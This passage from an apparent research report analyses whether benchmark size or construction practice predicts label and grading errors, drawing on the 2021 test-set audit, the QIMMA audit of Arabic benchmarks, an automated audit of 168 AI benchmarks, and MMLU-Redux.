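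This shortened the three benchmarks by almost half on average. Gupta and colleagues checked whether the shorter versions still ranked models sensibly by comparing 29 models' scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They also tried random cuts of the same size.

| Benchmark | Items, before → after | Correlation with Chatbot Arena, full benchmark | After filtering | After a random cut |
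|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 3,530 → 1,097 | 0.783 | 0.845 | 0.774 |
| MMLU | 14,042 → 8,000 | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 → 802 | 0.666 | 0.660 | 0.659 |

Filtering improved agreement with human preferences on ARC and, very slightly, on MMLU, but slightly reduced it on CommonsenseQA. With 29 models, only the gain on ARC is large enough to mean much. Removing items at random also did almost no harm, so thousands of these items were unnecessary for ranking models whose abilities differed this widely, though ranking models with nearly equal scores would still require them.

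The filter doesn't detect wrong answer keys. Gupta and colleagues also tried to remove those, without satisfactory results, and warn that the share of wrong keys may rise. The questions that all seven models answer correctly are mostly sound, so cutting them leaves the defective ones behind. If 5% of MMLU's items were defective and the filter removed none of them, the shorter version would have an error rate of 8.8%.

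Difficult items need the most checking. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates tests for models that act as judges, drops the hardest 5% of its items because they are the most likely to have wrong labels, even though hard items are the best at separating strong models.

### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

The best-known evidence that size itself causes label errors comes from Northcutt and colleagues, who audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. In each set, they flagged items for which a classifier that had not been trained on them predicted a different label with high confidence. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, and the original label counted as an error if fewer than three agreed with it. The two largest sets had too many flagged items to check, so the team checked a random sample and scaled up the result.

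| Test set | Items | Error rate | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20news | 7,532 | 1.09% | The newsgroup where the author posted the message |
| MNIST | 10,000 | 0.15% | The digit the writer was told to copy |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.54% | Image search by class name, then human filtering |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 5.85% | Image search by class name, then human filtering |
| AudioSet | 20,371 | 1.35% | Majority of three human raters |
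| IMDB | 25,000 | 2.90% | The reviewer's own score for the film |
| Caltech-256 | 29,780 | 1.54% | Image search, then human filtering |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5.83% | Image search, then crowd workers |
| Amazon Reviews | 9,996,437 | 3.90% | The customer's own star rating |
| QuickDraw | 50,426,266 | 10.12% | The object a player was told to draw |

The rank correlation between size and error rate is 0.67, with the three sets of 10,000 tied at their average rank. Randomly shuffling the error rates would produce a correlation that high only about 2% of the time. On its face, this is good evidence that larger test sets are worse.

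However, the correlation depends heavily on a few of the sets. It falls to 0.51 without Amazon Reviews and QuickDraw, a value that would arise by chance about one time in ten, and rises to 0.91 without CIFAR-100.

The error rates are also uncertain, because the audit checked only flagged items. Experts later reviewed ImageNet photographs, taking 67 seconds on each where crowd workers had taken five, and found label errors in about 16% of the unflagged ones too. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that ImageNet's true error rate was close to 20%, more than three times the figure in the table. The audit may have underestimated the other sets' error rates too, by different amounts. In AudioSet, the classifier flagged only 307 clips, of which workers confirmed 275, so the method could not have found an error rate above 1.5%, however many mistakes there were.

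The same table also contains evidence against the argument from size. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all have 10,000 test items, yet CIFAR-100's error rate is 39 times MNIST's. The two largest sets took their labels from their users' actions. Nobody could have paid people to examine QuickDraw's 50 million drawings, and its makers warned that a drawing might be unfinished or fail to match its label. The real cause of the errors may therefore be cheap labelling, which tends to accompany large size. Northcutt and colleagues attribute the lower error rates to simpler data, more careful labelling and closer human curation.

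But cheap labels don't explain the whole pattern either. MNIST and QuickDraw both labelled each item with what the person had been told to write or draw. The MNIST writers were census employees and school students copying digits onto a form, while the QuickDraw players were doodling in a game. The 20news labels cost nothing, yet their measured error rate is lower than that of every human-filtered set except CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used the same labelling procedure, so the elevenfold difference in their error rates must have another source. The most likely one is that choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among ten, especially in images only 32 pixels wide. Ten test sets are too few to separate the effects of size, labelling and difficulty, and a comparison across 168 benchmarks is a much stronger test of size.

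## The case that construction decides: the QIMMA audit of Arabic benchmarks

Another way to test the effect of size is to compare benchmarks with about the same number of items. QIMMA, the leaderboard for Arabic-language models, uses two benchmarks with about 14,000 items each, and its audit discarded 436 items from one and a single item from the other.

In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) describe the audit and conclude that scale alone is "neither sufficient nor necessary to predict quality". They think quality depends mainly on how a benchmark is built. The team, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, screened 14 benchmarks with more than 52,000 items, nearly all originally in Arabic. In two coding benchmarks, it reworded translated prompts instead of removing items, so the discard figures cover the other twelve.

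### How the audit judged an item

Two language models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, separately scored every item. AlQadi and colleagues chose them because both handle Arabic well and their training data differ. Each model received the question, the answer options, the recorded answer and any accompanying passage, and marked the item on ten yes-or-no criteria worth one point each. Three concern the text (readable, correctly spelled, grammatical), two the question (clear, complete) and two the recorded answer (well formed, correct). The other three are factual accuracy, appropriate terminology and overall coherence.

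If either model gave an item fewer than seven points, or the two disagreed significantly, native Arabic speakers reviewed it and decided whether to keep it. The team's post on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, describes a slightly different procedure, in which the team dropped an item immediately if both models scored it below seven and sent it to reviewers only if exactly one did. The team may therefore have discarded some items without human review.

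The point system catches garbled items more reliably than wrong answer keys. If a model marks the text as unreadable, it must also fail the item on six other criteria, which leaves at most three points. A clearly worded question with a wrong key should lose the point for a correct answer, and perhaps those for factual accuracy and coherence. Even if it loses all three, it keeps seven points and passes. The models were also instructed to award the factual-accuracy point when unsure. AlQadi and colleagues list wrong keys among the most serious problems they found, so the pipeline caught some, but it could easily have missed others.

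### What the audit discarded

The table lists the twelve benchmarks from smallest to largest, with MedArabiQ's two parts combined. Size and discard rate are each ranked from lowest to highest, and the three benchmarks with no discards share rank 2.

| Benchmark | Subject | Items | Discarded | Discard rate | Rank by size | Rank by rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabLegalQA | Saudi law | 79 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 2 |
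| AraDiCE-Culture | Regional culture | 180 | 0 | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| MedArabiQ | Medicine | 500 | 1 | 0.20% | 3 | 6 |
| AraTrust | Safety and ethics | 522 | 0 | 0% | 4 | 2 |
| MizanQA | Moroccan law | 1,769 | 41 | 2.32% | 5 | 11 |
| 3LM STEM | Science and mathematics | 2,609 | 1 | 0.04% | 6 | 5 |
| PalmX | Islamic and general culture | 3,001 | 25 | 0.83% | 7 | 10 |
| ArabCulture | Cultural common sense | 3,482 | 7 | 0.20% | 8 | 7 |
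| MedAraBench | Medicine | 4,960 | 33 | 0.67% | 9 | 9 |
| FannOrFlop | Poetry | 6,984 | 43 | 0.62% | 10 | 8 |
| GAT | Mathematical and verbal aptitude | 13,986 | 1 | 0.01% | 11 | 4 |
| ArabicMMLU | School and professional exams | 14,163 | 436 | 3.08% | 12 | 12 |

ArabicMMLU accounts for about three-quarters of all the discards. At ArabicMMLU's discard rate, GAT would have lost about 430 items instead of one, a difference too large to be due to chance. For a single discard, the counterpart of the rule of three puts the upper limit on the discard rate at roughly 4.7/n. For GAT, that limit is 0.03%, about a hundredth of ArabicMMLU's rate.

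In the smaller pair, MizanQA is shorter than 3LM STEM but had a higher discard rate. At MizanQA's rate, 3LM STEM would have lost about 60 items, but it lost only one. These pairs show that large size is neither sufficient nor necessary for a high discard rate. GAT is large and lost almost nothing, while MizanQA has fewer than 2,000 items and the second-highest rate.

The smaller pair is weaker evidence than it looks. *3LM* (Boussaha, AlQadi and colleagues, 2025) introduced 3LM STEM, which was built at the same institute, and six of the paper's eight authors also worked on QIMMA. A Qwen3 model extracted 865 of the questions from Arabic worksheets and exams and put them into a standard format, and the researchers then checked them by hand. One of the QIMMA judges is also a Qwen3 model. The questions may well be clean, but a Qwen judge is likely to pass text that a closely related model has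 formatted, and the two may miss the same errors. The team was not simply lenient with its own work, since it later reworded most of 3LM's translated coding prompts.

AlQadi and colleagues single out MizanQA for duplicates, so some of its 41 discards may have been sound questions that appeared twice. AlBallaa, AlTwairesh and colleagues (2025), in *GATmath and GATLc*, started with 18,035 questions and removed nearly 2,000 repeats before releasing GAT. Without that step, GAT would probably have had a much higher discard rate in an audit that removes duplicates, even with the same answer keys.

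GAT's single discard may also reflect the judges' limits. The questions come from practice material for the Saudi university entrance test and cover algebra, geometry, verbal analogies and reading. A model that can't solve a problem is unlikely to detect an error in the answer key. The best of the seven models that AlBallaa and colleagues tested got about two-thirds of the questions right. On QIMMA's own leaderboard, a version of the Qwen judge scores 25.9% on GAT, about the same as guessing among four options. That probably understates its ability, because the leaderboard compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options without letting it work through the problem. But *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, describes a later audit that removed 2.8% of GAT's mathematics questions and 5.3% of ArabicMMLU, a gap in the same direction as in QIMMA's audit but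 much narrower.

AlBallaa and colleagues published 16,052 GAT questions, 2,066 more than QIMMA lists, and QIMMA's discard table doesn't account for the difference. The most likely reason is that QIMMA used a different release. But if someone had removed those questions because they were faulty, GAT's true error rate before cleaning would have been far above 0.01%.

### Subjects that lost most of their items

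Discard rates also varied within ArabicMMLU, whose 40 subjects range from primary-school Islamic studies to driving tests. AlQadi and colleagues report that some subjects lost more than 80% of their items. Those subjects must be small, because the whole benchmark lost only 436 items, or 3.1%. Even if all 436 came from those subjects, they would have fewer than 545 items combined, less than 4% of the benchmark.

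*ArabicMMLU* (Koto, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the size of each subject, from 30 questions for middle-school computer science to 1,412 for high-school biology. Nine subjects, which together contain over half of the benchmark, have more than 545 questions each and so can't be among the worst affected. In a subject with 30 questions, 25 discards are enough to exceed 80%.

The quality of the rest of ArabicMMLU depends on how many items the damaged subjects contain. The table shows the possibilities if those subjects lost exactly 80% of their items.

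| Items in the damaged subjects | Discards there | Discards elsewhere | Discard rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 | 388 | 2.8% |
| 200 | 160 | 276 | 2.0% |
| 400 | 320 | 116 | 0.8% |
| 545 | 436 | 0 | 0% |

If the damaged subjects have 400 items, the other 13,763 have about the same discard rate as PalmX. ArabicMMLU's overall discard rate would then mostly reflect a few damaged subjects, and a user could fix the benchmark by leaving them out. If the damaged subjects have only 60 items, the defects are spread through the whole benchmark, and removing those subjects would hardly help.

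Either way, the differences between subjects are strong evidence that something other than total size matters. The subjects all belong to the same 14,163-item benchmark, so its size can't explain why one subject lost most of its questions while others lost few.

### Whether size predicts the discard rate

GAT and MizanQA rule out a strict law that larger benchmarks are worse, but larger benchmarks may still tend to be worse. A factor can predict an outcome well without being necessary or sufficient for it. Smoking, for example, is a very good predictor of lung cancer, even though many smokers never get the disease and some non-smokers do.

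AlQadi and colleagues plot size against discard rate, and larger benchmarks do tend to have higher discard rates. The rank correlation, calculated here from their table, is 0.60. Randomly shuffling the discard rates would produce a correlation that high only about 2% of the time. It is close to the 0.67 for the ten test sets in the 2021 audit. Taken alone, the correlation supports the view that AlQadi and colleagues reject.

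It depends heavily on which benchmarks are included, though.

| Benchmarks included | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 0.60 |
| All except GAT | 11 | 0.74 |
| All except the three with no discards | 9 | 0.13 |
| Only those with more than 1,000 items | 8 | −0.02 |

Most of the correlation comes from ArabLegalQA, AraDiCE-Culture and AraTrust, three small benchmarks with no discards. Leaving them out because of their results could bias the answer, so the last row uses a size cut-off instead. Among the eight benchmarks with more than 1,000 items, size and discard rate are unrelated.

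A clean result means little for a benchmark as small as ArabLegalQA, as the rule of three showed, and for AraDiCE-Culture the same rule allows a defect rate of up to 1.7%. The audit discarded about 0.4% of items across the benchmarks other than ArabicMMLU. At that rate, a set of 79 items would have no discards nearly three-quarters of the time, a set of 180 about half the time, and a set of 522, the size of AraTrust, about one time in eight.

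A single discard also changes a small benchmark's rate considerably. One discard would have raised ArabLegalQA's rate from zero to 1.3%, the third-highest in the table. If all three benchmarks had the highest rates that the rule of three allows, the correlation would be −0.22. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows that the audit can't establish even the direction of the relationship.

The eight larger benchmarks don't prove that size is irrelevant either. A moderate true correlation could easily go unnoticed among so few benchmarks, and GAT strongly influences the result. If GAT's score is near-perfect partly because the judges couldn't solve its questions, the true correlation is higher than the table suggests.

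### Preprocessing as the cause

AlQadi and colleagues are more confident about the cause in some places than in others. In the main text, they write that the differences between ArabicMMLU's subjects "likely" reflect how well the source material was preprocessed. In the caption of the chart of those differences, they drop the "likely" and attribute them to preprocessing. In another caption, they write that construction practices, not scale, "determine quality". But they identified the bad items and inferred the cause from the pattern, without tracing any preprocessing.

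The inference is reasonable. A fault affecting a whole file, such as a text encoding that garbles every line or an answer column shifted by one row, could ruin four-fifths of a subject, which separate mistakes by question writers are unlikely to do. Several of the defects that AlQadi and colleagues found look like faults of this kind: illegible characters, empty answer fields, answer numbers that pointed to nonexistent options, and questions about missing tables.

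Other explanations fit the same pattern. A website may have published a bad set of questions, which the benchmark's makers copied. One careless worker may have collected most of the questions in a small subject. The auditors may also have introduced the problem. Some ArabicMMLU questions depend on a passage, and if the judges didn't receive it, every question about it would look unanswerable. Careless collection would still be poor construction, but it needs a different remedy from a conversion fault.

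The audit's scoring system would also tend to make preprocessing look important even if wrong answer keys were the more common defect. An unreadable item can get at most three points, while one with a wrong key can still pass, so a benchmark damaged in conversion will have a higher discard rate than one with the same number of factual mistakes.

The known details of how the two largest benchmarks were made give the construction view some support. AlBallaa and colleagues built GAT from scanned practice papers, and they had no conversion tool that could handle Arabic, so they hired people to type out the questions. They tried out more than 90 freelancers, kept ten, and reviewed the work in batches of 300 questions. Two specialists, one in mathematics and one in language, then compared the typed questions with the original pages. ArabicMMLU's workers also collected their questions by hand, so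 manual work alone doesn't explain the difference. The check against the original pages might explain it, but so might the sources, since GAT relies on a single national exam and ArabicMMLU draws on material from eight countries. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

The audit shows that discard rates can differ widely between benchmarks of nearly equal size, and between subjects within one benchmark. Its explanation is still a plausible guess, but researchers could check it because Koto and colleagues had their workers record the web address of each source document. If the discarded questions in a subject with a high discard rate came mostly from one or two documents, while questions from other documents survived, the source or its processing would be the likely cause. Comparing the bad items with the original pages would then show whether the mistakes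 were already there.

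## Whether error rates follow size across 168 benchmarks

Junlin Wang and colleagues, who rescored the five leaderboards, ran the same audit on 168 benchmarks, compared with ten test sets in the 2021 study and twelve in the Arabic one. If small benchmarks are cleaner because people check them more carefully, error rates should rise with size. If construction determines quality instead, error rates should vary widely among benchmarks of the same size, and size should predict little. Whichever pattern holds, the case for large benchmarks requires error rates low enough that defects can't change how the models rank.

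### How the audit works

Some of the benchmarks appear in at least two of five recent release reports from AI developers, including those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The others come from papers accepted in 2025 for the benchmark track of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Wang and colleagues kept benchmarks from nine domains and left out those without a checkable answer.

Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses two agents. The first downloads the benchmark's code, data and paper, then writes a script that lists every task and the location of its instruction, reference answer and grading code. The second, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, opens those files one task at a time and looks for defects in the instruction, the environment and the evaluation.

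To rate a defect, the auditor imagines giving only the prompt to five experienced people in the field and considers whether most of them would produce an answer the grader accepts. A task that is clear but very hard has no defect. A minor defect is a gap that an expert could close with some deliberate work, such as consulting reference documents. A major defect means no one can fairly pass the task, either because expertise can't make up for what is missing or because the grader checks for something other than what the prompt specifies.

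One item in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with images, shows Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* from the convent of San Marco in Florence. The question is what kind of place the work was made for. The answer key has "royal palace", although "religious institution" is among the options, so the correct answer is marked wrong. The major category also includes graders that are far too lenient. One task in Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents, is to list three researchers who fit a detailed profile. The grader looks for two common Chinese names and doesn't check the third line.

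The auditor read the files for 34,285 tasks without seeing any model attempt them. It found at least one major defect in 8,819 tasks, or 25.7%, and only minor defects in another 15.1%. Northcutt and colleagues, who counted only wrong labels, estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across their ten test sets. The whole audit would have cost about $20,000 at the average of about 60 cents a task that Wang and colleagues measured on six benchmarks.

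### How often the auditor is right

Reviewers checked 56 of the major findings by hand and judged 73% correct and 91% at least partly correct. With so few findings, the 95% confidence interval for the 73% figure runs from about 60% to 83%. In one finding the reviewers rejected, the auditor had objected that a task required official web sources but accepted only a private individual's copy of some code. That objection looks reasonable, which suggests that human reviewers would also disagree with each other about some findings.

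The auditor also misses defects. Of 21 that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently repaired, it found 14 fully and three in part. If those success rates held on every benchmark, false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out, and the true rate would be about 28%. But for Terminal-Bench 2 the auditor could also read recordings of agents attempting the tasks. On eight benchmarks that it audited both with and without recordings, only about half of what it rated major with them was also rated major without them. The 25.7% figure comes from audits without recordings, so it may be too low.

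The boundary between minor and major defects is another source of error. Tu and colleagues warn that their automated auditor's severity labels are not calibrated, and Wang and colleagues accept that reasonable auditors will disagree about borderline cases. If every minor defect counted, the overall error rate would be 41%.

### Size and defects

Wang and colleagues list the number of tasks in each benchmark, how many the auditor examined and how many had major defects, but they did not compare size with error rates. The figures below are this report's own calculations from those counts. They cover 167 benchmarks, excluding MimeQA because its count of major defects is illegible.

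The rank correlation between size and the rate of major defects is about 0.07. Randomly shuffling the rates would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.22, well below the correlations of 0.67 in the 2021 audit and 0.60 in the QIMMA audit.

| Tasks in the benchmark | Benchmarks | Median rate of major defects | Range of the middle half | Lowest and highest |
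|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 26 | 21.8% | 6.7–50.0% | 0–100% |
| 100 to 499 | 37 | 16.3% | 6.0–32.8% | 0–99.1% |
| 500 to 1,999 | 39 | 20.0% | 4.2–37.0% | 0–79.0% |
| 2,000 to 9,999 | 39 | 19.5% | 6.5–32.5% | 0–98.5% |
| 10,000 and over | 26 | 27.1% | 14.5–40.6% | 0.5–88.0% |

The median error rates of the size groups differ by at most 11 percentage points, while the rates within each group range from almost zero to a maximum of 79% to 100%, depending on the group. A user can therefore infer very little about a benchmark's error rate from its size. Some very large benchmarks had almost no errors. For example, CPRet, a coding benchmark with 19,806 tasks, had one major defect among the 200 tasks that the auditor examined.

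A weak effect of size is still possible. The smallest size group is the least reliable because some of its recorded sizes look too small. SafeVideo is listed with one task and Fire360 with five, probably because the collecting agent counted whole files or sets of questions as tasks. Without the 26 benchmarks in that group, the correlation rises to 0.12, and the medians of the remaining groups climb from 16% to 27%. The correlation is also slightly positive in six of the seven domains with at least 14 benchmarks, ranging from 0.05 in science to 0.26 in mathematics; the exception is coding, at −0.15. None of these correlations can be distinguished from zero, and even a true correlation of 0.12 would account for less than 2% of the variation in the benchmarks' error-rate ranking.

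This weakens the argument that small benchmarks have lower error rates, but it doesn't support the argument that errors cancel out in large ones. The typical error rate in the largest group is 27%, which in the worst case could reverse a true gap of 37 points between two models.

### Four benchmarks of almost equal size

Four of the benchmarks have between 2,362 and 2,400 tasks, and their rates cover most of the possible range.

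| Benchmark | Tasks | Examined | With a major defect | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMM | 2,400 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| MME | 2,374 | 200 | 6 | 3.0% |
| LiveVQA | 2,384 | 200 | 85 | 42.5% |
| MedChain | 2,362 | 500 | 411 | 82.2% |

Chance in the choice of tasks can't explain gaps this wide. Such gaps also appear at other sizes. CAPability has 11,631 tasks and an error rate of 0.5%, while PAC Bench has 11,881 tasks and an error rate of 37%.

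The two cleanest benchmarks in the table, CMM and MME, are collections of short questions written by hand. Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, built CMM to test whether models report sights and sounds that aren't there. They collected 1,200 video and audio clips by hand and wrote two yes-or-no questions for each, one about something present and one about something absent. According to *MME* (2023), people wrote all of that benchmark's questions and answers by hand to avoid reusing public datasets that models might have seen in training.

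*MedChain* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has a much more complicated design. It uses 12,163 clinical cases from a Chinese medical website, and the audit covers the 2,362 set aside for testing. An agent has to choose a hospital department, question a simulated patient, interpret scans, make a diagnosis and propose treatment. For two of these stages, the score depends on how far the agent's list of examinations or treatments overlaps with the list in the original record, so an agent loses marks for ordering a sensible test that the real doctor didn't order.

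Case extraction also introduced at least one error. An example in Liu and colleagues' paper describes an eight-year-old and gives paediatrics as the correct department. But the patient has regular periods, uterine fibroids and an intrauterine device, so the extraction probably dropped a digit from her age. An agent that sensibly chose gynaecology would be marked wrong.

Five senior physicians reviewed 6,000 of MedChain's cases, almost half, and passed 94.7% of them. They saw each full case and judged whether it was realistic and whether its diagnosis and treatment were sound. The auditor asked whether an expert given only the prompt could produce the expected answer. A case can pass the physicians' review and fail the audit, so reviewing more cases in the same way would not have helped much.

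Some of the gap may still come from the auditor. It may have flagged valid items in MedChain, because the benchmark gives partial credit, which fits poorly with a test of whether experts would pass. It may also have passed wrong answers in CMM, because an auditor that works by reading files can't easily tell whether a dog barks in a recording. CMM's questions are also simpler than MedChain's, and simple questions leave fewer opportunities for mistakes, whoever writes them.

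### Differences between domains

Error rates differ more by domain than by benchmark size. The first percentage column below comes from Wang and colleagues' totals for each domain. The last two are calculated here from their list of benchmarks.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks with a major defect | Median benchmark | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14 | 13.2% | 6.3% | 0–59.0% |
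| Coding | 24 | 14.1% | 13.1% | 0.5–41.0% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 17.1% | 20.5% | 0.2–28.0% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 20.6% | 19.0% | 0–46.5% |
| Multimodal (mainly images) | 37 | 24.7% | 17.0% | 0–100% |
| Science | 15 | 25.7% | 27.4% | 2.5–50.0% |
| Professional work | 8 | 38.4% | 34.6% | 14.0–84.6% |
| Medicine | 17 | 41.5% | 32.0% | 0–97.5% |
| Safety | 22 | 42.2% | 26.9% | 0–99.1% |

The domain medians range from 6% to 35%, much wider than the 16% to 27% for the size groups. Part of the difference comes from having nine groups instead of five, two of them with only eight benchmarks each. A few very bad benchmarks also raise some of the domain totals. Three medical benchmarks (MedChain, CGBench and ClinBench) account for almost half of the major defects in medicine.

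Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to the complexity of the environment and the grading. A mathematics problem usually has a numerical answer, a grader that only compares numbers, and no environment that could fail. About 65% of the major defects in mathematics benchmarks are in the instructions. In safety and retrieval benchmarks, where a grader often has to judge a long answer, more than half of the defects are in the evaluation.

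Complex grading fits the error rates better as an explanation than complex environments do. Coding tasks often need a working computer, yet coding has the second-lowest error rate. Science questions hardly ever have an environment, yet their error rate is higher than that of agent benchmarks. Coding and mathematics both have graders that return the same result every time. One argument for the environment explanation is that the auditor only read files, and some broken environments show up only when an agent runs in them, so the rates for coding and agent benchmarks are probably too low.

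Benchmark size alone does not explain the spread in error rates within a domain. In mathematics, the auditor found major defects in none of 60 problems from the AIME, an American school competition, and in 59% of a sample from NaturalReasoning, which has more than 1.1 million questions. The smaller benchmark was cleaner in that pair, but the rate was 34% in HARDMath2, which has only 215 problems, and 3% in Reasoning Gym, which has 5,000.

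### How far the figures can be trusted

The highest rates are the most doubtful because they come from benchmarks that are not ordinary tests. The auditor found major defects in 197 of 200 tasks in BenchmarkCards, 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench and 26 of 27 in BenchRisk. BenchmarkCards is a format for documenting benchmarks, PrefCleanBench compares methods of cleaning training data, and BenchRisk catalogues ways in which benchmarks can fail. A documentation record has no question or correct answer for the auditor to check. Wang and colleagues intended to exclude benchmarks about evaluation itself, but they seem to have missed some. Without these three, the rate for safety falls from 42% to about 37%, which is still among the highest.

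Reviewers checked 56 findings from 12 benchmarks that leading developers use, but none from the three benchmarks with the highest error rates. Those rates are therefore unconfirmed, and the auditor may be right much less than 73% of the time on those three.

Mistakes of this kind could hide a real link between benchmark size and error rate. If the auditor flags too many items on some benchmarks and too few on others, for reasons unrelated to size, its mistakes add noise to the error rates and pull the correlation towards zero. A strong correlation would probably still be visible, but a moderate one could shrink to about 0.07.

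Sampling matters less. The auditor examined every task in only two of the benchmarks with 500 or more, and usually sampled 200 from each of the others. A random sample of that size gives an error rate within about 7 percentage points of the true rate, which is small compared with differences of 40 or 80 points. But it can miss a small, badly damaged part of a benchmark that has many distinct parts, such as the worst subjects in ArabicMMLU.

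### The missing study

The audit is evidence against size as a predictor of error rates, but it doesn't show that construction predicts them well. Domain is only a rough stand-in for construction. Two medical benchmarks can differ in where their cases come from, who wrote the answers and how the grader works, and Wang and colleagues did not record any of this.

Smaller studies have linked particular practices to errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined tasks that five benchmarks had marked as failed. In WebArena, which compares the agent's answer with a key, 21.7% of these failure verdicts rejected acceptable work. In WorkArena, where a program checks the final state of the software, none of the 24 verdicts examined was wrong, although a sample that small is consistent with an error rate of up to about 12%. All five benchmarks test the same kind of agent, so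 domain can't explain the difference. The type of grader doesn't fully explain it either, because OSWorld also checks the final state and 14% of its failure verdicts rejected valid solutions.

Another practice, keeping only the items that current models get wrong, makes a benchmark harder. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that it also raises the share of wrong labels in image benchmarks. Gupta and colleagues warned of the same side effect from their filter.

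*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveyed how the makers of many datasets managed label quality, which is close to the record a wider study would need. But only 18% of the publications with human annotation reported an error rate. The median reported rate was 6%, typically from a check of about 200 items, which leaves a margin of roughly 3 points either way. Dataset makers who measure and publish their error rates are also probably more careful than those who don't.

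To settle the question, a study would need a record of how each benchmark was built and an outside audit of its errors. Researchers would read the paper and code for each of the 168 benchmarks and note the source of the material, how it was converted, who wrote the answers, how many people checked them independently and how the grader works. They would have to do this without knowing the error rates, because knowing that MedChain had a rate of 82% could bias their judgment of its design. They could then fit two models on some of the benchmarks, one predicting error rates from size and the other from construction practices, and test which was more accurate on the rest.

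Wang and colleagues have released their findings for every task, so half of the data is already available. With 168 benchmarks, researchers could compare perhaps ten or fifteen practices before chance patterns became a serious problem. Careful teams also tend to follow many good practices at once, so it is hard to tell which one helped. Building the same set of questions in two ways, for instance with and without a second person solving each one, would better separate the effects.

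The combined data would also show whether size itself affects the error rate. Makers of very large benchmarks often have to generate or copy items automatically, which could raise the error rate regardless of size. If larger benchmarks still had higher error rates than smaller ones built the same way, the case for keeping benchmarks small would be much stronger than it is with the current figures.

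## How source material and its processing produce defective items

Benchmark makers rarely write every item from scratch. They copy questions from exams and textbooks, reuse older benchmarks, compute answers from existing data, translate items from English, or label documents that someone else collected for another purpose. Each method has typical faults, and one fault can spoil hundreds of items.

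### Copying questions from exams and textbooks

Students collected MMLU's 14,042 questions by hand from free websites. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) re-annotated 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects and released the result as MMLU-Redux. For each question, they judged whether the wording and options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key matched it. They also searched the web for the original question to compare the two versions.

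"Are We Done with MMLU?" found defects in 338 of the 5,700 MMLU questions it reviewed, or 5.9%. Weighting each subject by its size gives an estimate of 6.49% for the whole benchmark. The weighted figure is higher because professional law, by far the largest subject, has an error rate of 18% and accounts for almost a third of the expected defects. Wrong answer keys make up less than a quarter of the defects, and unclear questions are nearly twice as common as wrong keys.

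| Subject | Questions in MMLU | Defective, out of 100 checked | Source and main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 57 | Mostly a textbook's online resources; 33 wrong keys |
| Logical fallacies | 163 | 26 | Partly online flashcards; missing instructions |
| College chemistry | 100 | 25 | Textbooks and standard exams; 21 wrong keys |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 18 | No jurisdiction stated; 11 questions with several correct options |
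| Business ethics | 100 | 14 | Only the last line of some multi-part questions |
| Formal logic | 126 | 13 | Mostly one educational website, with errors of its own |
| High-school statistics | 216 | 2 | Exam practice website; two answers copied wrongly |
| Jurisprudence | 108 | 1 | Mostly one textbook |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 0 | University final exams |

Many of the unclear questions lost their context in copying. One logical-fallacies item consists only of an argument that Timothy is inedible because he is spoiled. The original page had an instruction to name the fallacy in each passage, but MMLU omits it. Some security-studies questions use abbreviations that an earlier question in the same textbook chapter had defined. Three high-school psychology questions have options such as "I only" and "II only" but no numbered statements.

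Splitting text into a question and its options caused other faults. Some college chemistry questions ran over several lines, and part of the question became option A while option D disappeared. Other questions originally had five options and lost the correct one, which was last, when someone cut them to four. Some numbers also changed. In astronomy, 10¹⁶ became 1016, and in a psychology question, 0.12 became 0.42.

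Some errors were already in the source. A formal-logic question treats (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two formulas are equivalent. Gema and colleagues attribute such errors to the source website. They suspect a parsing fault in virology because many of the wrong answer keys are on easy questions, such as what a pandemic is. This explanation is plausible, but MMLU's creators documented little of their procedure, so it is hard to trace which step failed. Jurisprudence also came mostly from a textbook and had one defect, so textbook material is not in itself the problem.

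The number of questions in a subject doesn't predict its error rate. The rank correlation across the 57 subjects, calculated from Gema and colleagues' counts, is 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.26 to 0.26. College chemistry and medical genetics have 100 questions each, so the reviewers checked every one. They found 25 defects in college chemistry and none in medical genetics.

A clean result also depends on which defects the reviewers looked for. MMLU-Redux found no defects in college physics, although about 20% of the questions were duplicates. Unlike QIMMA's audit, it doesn't count duplicates as defects.

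### How ArabicMMLU's exams were collected

For ArabicMMLU, Koto and colleagues also employed ten native Arabic speakers to copy exam questions by hand. Six of them, students and research assistants in computer science, first found suitable web pages. All ten then spent up to two months copying questions, with quotas of 1,000 to 2,000 each. Their instructions were to take only questions with an answer key, leave out any with images or tables, and copy a shared passage into every question that depended on it. A program then removed repeated questions and those without a key, which left 14,575.

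Two native speakers checked 100 random questions, using any resources they wanted, including search engines, and on average agreed with 96% of the answer keys. The sample is small, so the true share of wrong keys could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. That range includes the 3.1% of items that QIMMA's audit discarded.

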